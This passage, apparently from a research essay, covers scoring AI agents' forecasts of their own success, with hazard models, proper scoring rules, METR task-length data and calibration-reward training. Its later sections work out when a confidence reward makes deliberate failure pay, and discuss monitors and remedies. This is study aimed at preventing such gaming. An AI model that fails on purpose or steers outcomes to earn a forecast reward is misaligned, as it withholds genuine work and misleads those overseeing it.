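| 1 | 0.060 | 0.056 |

The loss falls by three-quarters only because success becomes rare among the remaining runs. The forecaster still has no information that separates one run from another. *Dynamic predictions of kidney graft survival in the presence of longitudinal outliers* (2019) warns of the same effect in transplant patients and compares the Brier loss at each landmark with the loss of a reference model that uses no information about the individual patient. The forecaster in the table scores zero in every row on this scale, which works like the Brier skill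 score.

A landmark can be an event instead of a fixed step. *Dynamic Risk Prediction Triggered by Intermediate Events Using Survival Tree Ensembles* (2020) makes a new prediction when an intermediate event happens to the patient. For a coding agent, that event could be the first time it runs the tests. Runs may be at more similar stages of the work at that point than at step 20, but the results apply only to runs in which the agent runs the tests.

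### Which scores reward honest forecasts

The most popular score in survival analysis is the concordance index, or c-index. Among pairs of cases where one is known to have had the event before the other, it measures how often that case also had the higher predicted risk. It uses the same scale as AUROC.

The c-index rewards predicting which runs succeed earliest, but the forecast may be about whether a run succeeds at all. Suppose half of the tasks are quick and half are slow. An agent has a 0.5 probability of succeeding on each task, at step 5 if the task is quick and at step 25 if it is slow. Otherwise it never succeeds. The correct forecast of success within 30 steps is 0.5 for every task, which gives a c-index of 0.50. A forecaster who says 0.6 for the quick tasks and 0.4 for the slow ones gets 0.60, because quick successes come before slow ones.

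*The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (Blanche, Kattan and Gerds, 2018) constructs a medical version. Every patient has the same 63% risk of the event by the deadline, so the true risk has a c-index of 50%. A marker that is related to when the event happens, but not to the risk of it happening by the deadline, has a c-index of 61.9%.

They recommend AUROC at the deadline, which compares the cases that have had the event by then with those that haven't. No forecast can score higher than the true risk, so the measure is proper in their sense, although any forecast that ranks the cases in the same order scores equally well. In the example with quick and slow tasks, both forecasters score 0.5. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (2013) averages such AUROCs over many landmarks. Since the weights don't depend on the forecasts,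 a dishonest forecaster can't score higher than an honest one on the average either.

Scoring forecasts of the full survival curve raises similar problems. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (Rindt, Hu and colleagues, 2021) proves that a widely used time-dependent version of the c-index isn't proper. In the paper's example, a forecaster must rank cases by their hazard at each moment to score well, rather than by their chance of surviving until then. A false curve built this way scored 0.749, while the true curve scored 0.541. *A Proper Concordance Index for Time-Varying Risk* (Gandy and Matcham, 2022) proposes a replacement for when the order of the risks changes over time.

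The Brier score at a deadline is strictly proper if every case's status at the deadline is known. Benchmarks that give all runs the same step limit meet this condition when the forecast is for success by a deadline no later than that limit. If some runs are cut off earlier, the usual version of the score gives extra weight to other runs to make up for them. Rindt and colleagues show that this version is proper when the cut-offs are unrelated to the features of the case and the weights are exactly right. In an example that broke the first condition, a false forecast had a lower loss (0.204) than the true one (0.220).

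The recommended score is the log score, adapted for runs that are cut off before they finish. If a run ends at step 12, its loss is the negative log of the probability the forecaster gave to that outcome at that step. If it is cut off after step 12, its loss is the negative log of the probability the forecaster gave to the run still being unfinished at that point. The score is proper as long as, among runs with the same known features, the cut-off is unrelated to when the run would have ended.

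For an agent, the same loss is a sum over steps. If the hazards are 6% for success and 4% for failure, each of the 11 steps before a success at step 12 adds −ln 0.9 = 0.105, and the success itself adds −ln 0.06 = 2.81, for a total of 3.97. A forecaster can therefore state, at every step, the chance that the run will succeed, fail or continue at the next one. As in Dawid's original scheme, each forecast has its own outcome, which is known one step later, and the scoring needs no weights that depend on the length of the run.

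But a survival forecast is different from F_t. Raghu and colleagues point out that a survival forecast describes a probability that can only grow as the deadline moves later, whereas a running forecast of success can rise or fall. An agent might also predict its next step well but be poor at predicting whether it will succeed 100 steps later.

### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

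If agents that get through the early part of a task rarely fail later, a supervisor can watch them less closely after the first hour. Several analyses since 2025 have tried to find out whether this is true using data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. METR records how long each task takes a human and whether the agent succeeds.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task length increases by a fixed amount, the half-life. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be 0.32 times the length at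 which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. This constant hazard would make sense if a task consists of many subtasks and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

Human success rates fell more slowly. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%.

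Hamilton (2026) then fitted a Weibull curve, in which the success rate at length t is e^(−(t/s)^k). The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. k was below 1 for all the models, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. In February 2026, Ord accepted this evidence in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and gave up the constant-hazard model.

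The shape matters most for very short and very long tasks. If an agent succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks, then with k = 1 it succeeds on 6% of four-hour tasks and 99% of 52-second tasks. With k = 0.6, it succeeds on 20% of four-hour tasks but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 3 seconds. The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right at these extremes. METR's log-logistic curve fitted about as well as the Weibull, and Ord notes that its 99% length is about 20 times the Weibull's.

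A deeper problem, which Ord had already raised in a footnote in 2025, is that the average hazard can fall over time even when each task's hazard stays constant. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 1% per minute and the other half 10%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%. After 20 minutes, 82% of the attempts at the easy tasks have survived, but only 12% of the attempts at the hard ones, so the average among the surviving attempts has fallen to 2.2%.

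Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a mix of easy and hard tasks can always explain the falling hazard. Any Weibull curve with a k below 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant or even rising hazard, and so could any log-logistic curve that is not too steep. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave a k of 0.53, close to the values that had persuaded Ord.

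Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a run succeeds on a task of length t and difficulty Z with probability e^(−Z(t/s)^k). If two runs of that task are independent, both succeed with probability e^(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is the success probability of a single run on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. This holds for every Z, so it also holds on average if the distribution of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.

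Suppose an agent solves 60% of 30-minute tasks, 53% of 42-minute tasks and 45% of one-hour tasks, and we run it twice on each 30-minute task. If both runs succeed on 45% of them, that equals the single-run success rate on tasks twice as long, so k = 1 and the hazard is constant. If both succeed on 53%, that equals the single-run rate on tasks only 1.4 times as long, so k = 2 and the hazard rises. The more often two runs of a task agree, the more of the apparent decline in hazard comes from differences between tasks.

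Tran-Truong and Le use a simpler sign of such differences. For the two Django tasks with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the overall rate is 0.5, so two unrelated runs would both succeed 25% of the time, whereas two runs of the same task both succeed (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41% of the time.

In METR's data, Zhao found no model whose repeated runs clearly showed a falling hazard. In the older of two data releases, pairs of runs from different batches gave evidence against a constant or falling hazard for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, the same test gave such evidence for three of five models, but for none of ten when Zhao used all pairs of runs on tasks with directly measured human times.

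Even a k above 1 could mean either that agents' errors compound as they work or that long tasks are harder for agents than human completion times suggest. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because it never includes the same task at two lengths. Running agents on progressively longer opening parts of the same task could separate them.

None of these analyses covers when a run went wrong. The Terminal-Bench labels do, and the decisive error came at step 7 in the median run and step 12 on average, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. These early errors are weak evidence that later steps are safer, because if runs have a constant 10% chance of ending at each step, half of them end by step 7 and the average is 10. Showing that later steps are safer would require knowing how many runs of the same task were still sound at each step.

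### A hazard model fitted step by step

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, September 2026) estimated hazards directly from the steps of 84,540 runs. It adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either took a reward of 1, which ended the run, or kept waiting for a reward of 2. Eight models played under 64 combinations of conditions, such as being told to act as a child or being able to see what other agents had done.

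The data had one row for each step that an agent reached, marked 1 if it took the reward there and 0 if it waited. A logistic regression then estimated the hazard h_t from

ln(h_t/(1 − h_t)) = α_t + the effects of the conditions and the model.

The term α_t lets the basic risk differ at every step. An agent that waited to the end contributed 20 rows of zeros.

Acting as a child multiplied the odds of giving in at any step by 8.65, compared with acting as an adult. If the adult's hazard is 1% per step, the child's is about 8%, and over 20 steps 18% of the adults and 81% of the children would give in. Requiring the agent to question itself before acting raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices made no clear difference.

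The hazards also give a running forecast. On average, 82.4% of the agents waited to the end and 6.2% gave in at the first step. Once an agent gets past the first step, the forecast that it will wait to the end should therefore rise from 0.82 to 0.88 (0.824/0.938), even if its reasoning gives no clue about its intentions. Bogdanov and colleagues didn't test such forecasts, so we don't know how well they would score.

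The pooled model would probably fit some agents poorly. The survival curves for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku were nearly flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite often gave in at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had one period of high risk early and another late. A regression with a single set of step effects α_t can raise or lower an agent's risk at every step, but it can't move the risk from early steps to late ones, so each agent would need its own step effects.

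The task is also simpler than real work in ways that suit the method. There is only one way to fail, failure is visible at once, and success means lasting 20 steps. A coding task would require a second hazard for success and a way to determine when unnoticed errors occurred. The models are older and mostly small, too.

### When hazards add something to a plain forecast

Hazards are most useful when time costs money. Suppose each step costs $1 and a success is worth $40. Two runs each have a 0.5 chance of eventual success, so their success forecasts are the same. The first has a 10% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure at each step, so it will last another 5 steps on average. The second has a 1% chance of each, so it will last another 50 on average. Continuing the first run is worth $20 − $5 = $15, and continuing the second is worth $20 − $50 = −$30.

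They also help set a step limit. In the first example, raising the limit from 10 to 30 steps increases the success rate from 0.39 to 0.575, while removing it adds only another 0.025. An evaluator can work this out from one batch of runs, as long as some were allowed to run for 30 steps or more.

The forecast F_t should beat a baseline, which is the success rate of runs still going at step t. We can also calculate this baseline from the hazards in past runs, for any step limit up to the longest one those runs had.

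If every run has the same limit and a known outcome, and the only question is whether the agent will succeed within that limit, a plain forecast of success, scored with the Brier score, is enough. It needs no assumption about the shape of the hazard, and it doesn't matter at which step a hidden error became fatal. A supervisor who also cares about cost can ask for a forecast of the remaining steps and score it separately.

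## Using the score to train the agent

A score that rewards honest forecasts can also serve as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Hathidara used a proper score this way to teach the small model Qwen2.5-7B to forecast its own success at every step. But the agent also chooses the actions that decide the outcome, so it can improve its score by making the outcome easier to predict.

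### How the training works

The agent makes six attempts at each task. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares every step with the rest of the group. The training signal for a step is

A = (Y − Ȳ) + (r − r̄),

where Y is the outcome of that attempt, Ȳ is the share of the six attempts that succeeded, r is the reward for the confidence stated at that step, and r̄ is the group's average of r. If A is positive, training makes the step's action and stated confidence more likely, and if A is negative, less likely. The main part of r is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated confidence. This is 1 minus the Brier loss, so higher is better. A correctly formatted confidence earns another 0.2.

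Suppose two of the six attempts succeed and r̄, leaving out the format reward, is 0.70. The first part of A is then 0 − 0.33 = −0.33 at every step of a failed attempt. If the agent said 0.8 at one of these steps, the confidence reward is 0.36 and A is −0.67. If it said 0.1, the confidence reward is 0.99 and A is −0.04. When all six attempts fail, the first part of A is zero at every step, so only the confidence reward trains the agent to lower its forecasts.

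None of the four versions that Hathidara trained on live tasks uses the Brier reward alone. Two add a "spread" term, 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at c = 0.5 and is meant to keep the confidences from collapsing to 0 or 1. If q is the agent's true chance of success, this term changes the best report, the one with the highest expected reward, from q to (q + 0.2)/1.4. An agent with no chance of success therefore does best by reporting 0.14. The other two instead reward distance from the group's average confidence. The average can still be right, but the best report is about two-thirds farther from the average than q is.

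Two of the four versions also give successes and failures equal total weight within a group. These weights depend on the outcome, which makes the score improper. On a task solved once in six attempts, an agent that knows nothing about the current attempt gets the best expected score by forecasting 0.5 instead of the actual success rate of about 0.17.

### Results on live tasks

The agent trained on ALFWorld, the simulated household, for 120 rounds of four tasks each. Hathidara then tested it on 128 other tasks. A control group received only the reward for correct formatting. The last three columns of the table cover the first three steps of each run.

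| Training | Runs that succeeded | ECE, all steps | AUROC, all pairs | AUROC between tasks | Same-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.689 | 0.825 | 0.606 |
| Format only | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.708 | 0.858 | 0.571 |
| Brier + spread | 19.4% | 0.115 | 0.761 | 0.862 | 0.585 |
| Balanced Brier + spread | 19.7% | 0.114 | 0.765 | 0.856 | 0.657 |
| Brier + distance | 18.9% | 0.054 | 0.790 | 0.897 | 0.661 |
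| Balanced Brier + distance | 20.3% | 0.053 | 0.737 | 0.848 | 0.587 |

Much of the large fall in ECE comes from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while only 5.7% of the untrained agent's steps belonged to successful runs. The two spread versions still have an ECE of about 0.115, which is roughly what the spread term rewards. With an average success rate of 0.057, the best reports under that term average 0.18, about 0.12 too high.

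The Brier loss over all steps fell to between 0.044 and 0.054, little better than the 0.054 from always forecasting the base rate. Over the first three steps, the trained agents' losses were between 0.137 and 0.157, just below the 0.161 of the best constant forecast. The trained forecasts therefore contain a little information beyond the base rate.

Early AUROC rose in all four versions, but task success hardly changed. Training mainly helped the agent's forecasts identify sooner which tasks it would fail. Before training, the agent forecast about 0.5 at the first step for every task, and its forecasts began to differ only after it had seen the result of an action. Training raised first-step AUROC from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Averaged over three steps, the untrained agent's confidence already ranked tasks well, and only one version improved that ranking by more than chance could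 explain.

This matters to someone deciding at step 1 whether to let the agent continue. Among the tenth of early steps where the agent was most confident, the share from successful runs rose from 49% before training to between 56% and 66% after. But the training would not have helped a user who attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest average early confidence, because their success rate would have been about 35% to 36% both before and after.

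Before training, Hathidara chose same-task AUROC over the first three steps as the main test, and no version passed it. Only 7 to 13 tasks had both successes and failures before and after training, and on those tasks all four estimated changes were slightly negative. A modest improvement or decline is still possible with so few tasks.

On TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, same-task AUROC rose by 0.265 at the first step (interval 0.107 to 0.428) and by 0.070 over the first three steps (0.010 to 0.130), but it did not rise over whole runs. The success rate also rose, from 14.6% to 26.2%. After training, same-task AUROC over the first three steps was still only 0.506, which is about chance, up from slightly below chance. The format-only agent reached 0.517, and Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the confidence reward alone.

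The AUROC of a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, rose from 0.697 to 0.729 on ALFWorld, a change that could be due to chance. Hathidara learned little from live training on WebShop because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of runs. Each live experiment used a single training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary across runs.

### Six rewards with similar results

Hathidara also trained the model on recorded WebShop runs. Given the start of a run, the model produced an action and a confidence. One part of the reward was for matching the recorded action, and another part, for the confidence, took one of six forms.

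| Confidence reward | Proper? | AUROC (interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical | Yes | 0.882 (0.837–0.921) |
| Brier | Yes | 0.864 (0.822–0.903) |
| Ranking successes above failures | No, uses only the order | 0.845 (0.791–0.894) |
| Absolute difference | No | 0.839 (0.788–0.887) |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.828 (0.770–0.880) |
| Value of deciding whether to continue | No | 0.820 (0.773–0.863) |
| None | – | 0.559 (0.479–0.636) |

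The results show that some reward for confidence helps a lot. They don't show that an improper reward is as good as a proper one, because AUROC measures only the order of the forecasts. The absolute difference rewards exaggeration, and an agent that exaggerates can rank runs correctly even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Comparing the Brier loss or ECE of the six versions on the same runs would show whether this happened, but Hathidara compares them only by AUROC.

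The test also had little power to distinguish the six rewards, since repeating the Brier training from different random starts gave results from 0.823 to 0.864, a range about two-thirds as wide as the one across all six. The method that turned rewards into updates mattered more than the choice of reward. With a ranking reward and a spread term, GRPO reached 0.613 and 0.676 in two runs, while a variant that compares each attempt with the average of the others reached 0.801 and 0.876.

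A proper reward doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts either. Before training, Hathidara raised the share of successful steps in the WebShop data from 7.2% to 35%, which multiplies the odds of success by about 7. An agent that learned this data perfectly would forecast 0.44 where the true chance was 0.10. *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards such as the Brier score tends to make calibration worse in practice, even though the true probability would earn the best expected score.

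### When certain failure earns more than trying

If an agent's chance of success is q, the expected Brier reward for an honest forecast is 1 − q(1 − q). An agent with a 60% chance of success can expect 0.76 at each step. If it wanders until the step limit and forecasts 0 throughout, it gets the full reward of 1 at each step. That forecast is honest, because the agent has ensured that it will fail. A proper score doesn't prevent this, since it only gives the agent a reason to report its actual chance of success, however low.

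Training normally rewards success as well. Suppose the total reward is

Y + w(1 − (c − Y)²),

where w is the weight on the forecast. An agent that tries and forecasts honestly can expect q + w(1 − q(1 − q)). An agent that makes sure to fail gets w. Trying is better if

q + w − wq(1 − q) > w.

Subtracting w from both sides and dividing by q leaves 1 > w(1 − q), or

w < 1/(1 − q).

For q = 0.5, the limit on w is 2. With w = 1, an agent that tries earns 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25 on average, more than the 1 it would earn by making failure certain. With w = 3, it earns 0.5 + 2.25 = 2.75 on average by trying, less than the 3 it would earn by making failure certain.

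Training usually changes an agent gradually, though, so the agent may never learn to fail every time if each small step toward that lowers the reward. The derivative of the expected total with respect to q, the chance of success, is 1 − w(1 − 2q). Lowering q slightly therefore raises the expected total only if q is below 0.5 and w is above 1/(1 − 2q).

| Chance of success if the agent tries | Certain failure earns more if w is above | A slightly lower chance earns more if w is above |
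|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | never |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | never |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | never |

The problem should thus appear first on hard tasks, where failing on purpose is also hardest to notice.

Small weights on each forecast can add up to a large total when the agent is scored at every step. Suppose a run has 20 steps, q stays at 0.5 until the end, and each forecast has a weight of 1. Trying earns 0.5 + 20 × 0.75 = 15.5 on average, while certain failure earns 20. Trying is better only if the weight per step is below 0.1. If evidence arrives during the run, the forecasts become more certain on average, which raises this limit somewhat. In the running example, where q goes from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, the expected losses add up to 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Trying is then better if the weight per step is below 0.5/0.41 = 1.22, compared with 1 if q had stayed at 0.5.

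Adding up positive scores also rewards long runs. With a weight of 1 per step, an agent with perfect forecasts gets 1 + 5 = 6 if it succeeds at step 5, but 30 if it fails at step 30. Subtracting the Brier loss instead of adding 1 minus the loss removes this bonus for length.

Hathidara's training signal avoids both problems because each step receives the result of the run plus only its own forecast score, with w = 1, so later scores don't count towards earlier actions. The same reward would be risky in the many reinforcement learning methods that credit an action with all the rewards that follow it.

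Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, studied models that give one answer and one confidence. They prove that the Brier reward with w = 1 gives a model no reason to choose answers that are certain to be wrong. With that reward, the expected total for an honest forecast is 1 + q², which always rises with q. They also point out that the log score lacks this protection because its penalties are unbounded. If the reward is Y minus the log loss, an agent with an even chance of success expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 from trying, while certain failure earns 0. Trying has a higher expected reward than certain failure only when the chance of success is above about 0.65.

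### Forecasters who influence events

The standard theory rules this problem out by assuming that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* traces it back to McCarthy (1956). Companies that reward employees for predictions can't rely on this assumption. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) gives the example of an internal prediction market on whether a product will be released, which may give someone a reason to sabotage the release.

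In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and predicts its result. The client always follows the recommendation. If the client pays the expert by the Brier score, the expert does best by recommending the action whose result is easiest to predict, even if that result is certain to be bad.

They prove that a payment rule can avoid this only if it amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's success. The number of shares may depend on the forecast but can never be negative, because the expert would then profit from failure. Such a rule can reward honesty only about the recommendation and the expected value of the recommended action, not about how uncertain the action's result is.

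The reward for an agent fits this description. Since Y is 0 or 1, Y² = Y, and we can rewrite the total as

w − wc² + Y(1 − w + 2wc).

The last bracket is the number of shares, which is the extra reward the agent gets for succeeding once it has stated c. At c = 0, it is 1 − w. The number of shares is never negative if w is at most 1, but if w is 2, an agent that has stated 0 loses 1 when it succeeds.

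In another approach, by Chen, Kash and Ruberry, the expert forecasts the result of every possible action, and the client chooses partly at random, giving every action some chance of being chosen. The client divides the score by the probability of the chosen action, so that rarely chosen actions count as much as common ones on average. An agent's supervisor could do this when choosing between continuing and restarting, but it would sometimes have to take the worse option, and the scores would be very noisy.

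A forecast can also change the outcome directly. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when this happens, the best-scoring forecast under any strictly proper rule can differ from the probability that results from it. Suppose a supervisor gives more help to promising runs, so that a run with forecast F succeeds with probability 0.2 + 0.5F. The only accurate forecast is 0.4. But the expected Brier loss is 0.2 + 0.1F, so the agent minimizes it by forecasting 0, even though the chance of success is then 0.2. In the paper's simulations with the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

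For yes-or-no events, some proper rules can make this error arbitrarily small, but only by weighting accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that strictly proper rules don't deter forecasters from manipulating events, and constructs a class of rules that does deter them in a model that allows audits.

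### Keeping the score from steering the agent

The most direct remedy is to separate doing the task from forecasting whether it will be finished. Oesterheld and Conitzer give an example with two experts, one paid according to the result of the action and the other according to the Brier score for predicting that result. For an agent, the first expert would be the model doing the task, and the second would be a monitor trained on that model's runs.

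On a version of HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed, Damani and colleagues compared a model trained both to answer and to state its confidence with a model trained only to answer, paired with a separate classifier. The combined model had an accuracy of 62.1%, an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. The answer-only model had an accuracy of 63.0%, and the better of the classifiers tested with it had an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. Separating the two tasks made the forecasts slightly worse and required a second large model. Separation also works only if the monitor can't affect the run, and the monitor gains some influence over the outcome if its forecasts trigger alarms or go back to the agent.

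In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes making forecasters compete. Each one's score depends on how much better it predicts than the other, so neither gains from an outcome that is easier for both to predict. This could suit two monitors advising the same supervisor.

The second remedy is to give the score a small weight. If the weights of all the forecasts in a run add up to at most 1, and the score counts as a loss, an honest agent never does better by failing on purpose. With a limit of 30 steps, a weight of 1/30 per step keeps the total at or below 1.

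But the agent can still prefer a predictable route to a better one. Suppose one route through a ten-step task has a 60% chance of success, with the outcome uncertain until the end, and another has a 55% chance, with the outcome settled after the first step. With a weight of 0.1 per step, the first route scores 0.60 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.36. The second scores 0.55 − 0.1 × 0.2475 = 0.525, because it has no further loss once the outcome is clear. The first route scores higher only if the weights add up to less than about 0.23. Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem describes this difficulty, which arises because scoring a sequence of forecasts rewards the agent for knowing the outcome early as well as for succeeding.

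The third remedy is to train the actions only on success and the forecasts only on the score. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) did this for single answers. The model writes its answer and then its confidence, and each part is trained only on its own signal. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B solved 40.0% after training for correctness alone, 32.8% with Damani and colleagues' combined reward, and 41.6% with separate signals. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the averages were 57.4%, 56.5% and 60.8%, in the same order.

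With this method, training an agent's forecasts can still affect its actions. If the forecasts stay in its context, a forecast of 0 could lead the agent to give up. The run then fails, the forecast turns out to be right, and training makes a forecast of 0 more likely next time. Asking for forecasts in a copy of the conversation that is then discarded prevents this. The same parts of the model also produce both the actions and the forecasts, so training one can change the other.

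Training on recorded runs, as Hathidara did, more completely prevents the agent from gaining by failing, because nothing it says can change how those runs ended. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also recommend holding the outcome fixed while improving the forecast. The drawback is that the outcomes reflect how the agent acted when the runs were recorded. Once training changes how it acts, its chance of success may change too, so it needs new recordings.

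### Whether agents have learned to fail

In theory, an agent might fail deliberately to get a better score, but no one appears to have observed this so far. Success stayed level in Hathidara's ALFWorld runs and rose on TextWorld. Those results don't test the prediction, because with w = 1 and scores not added up, the agent has no reason to fail even in theory. The same is true of Damani and colleagues' work, in which accuracy barely changed.

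The drop on AIME24 looks more like the predicted effect, but Ma and colleagues explain it differently. They argue that in an overconfident model, the changes that lower confidence tend to work against those that raise accuracy, so training for both at once slows learning. The weight was again 1, and at that weight a model can't increase its reward by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

A direct test would be to train copies of one agent with scores added up over the run, using a different weight on the scores for each copy. If the prediction is right, success should fall first on tasks the agent rarely solves. This should happen once the weight passes the limit for those tasks, and the agent's forecasts on them should become more accurate. Training more copies on the same scores, but blocking the gradient from the scores to the actions, would show whether the score caused the change.
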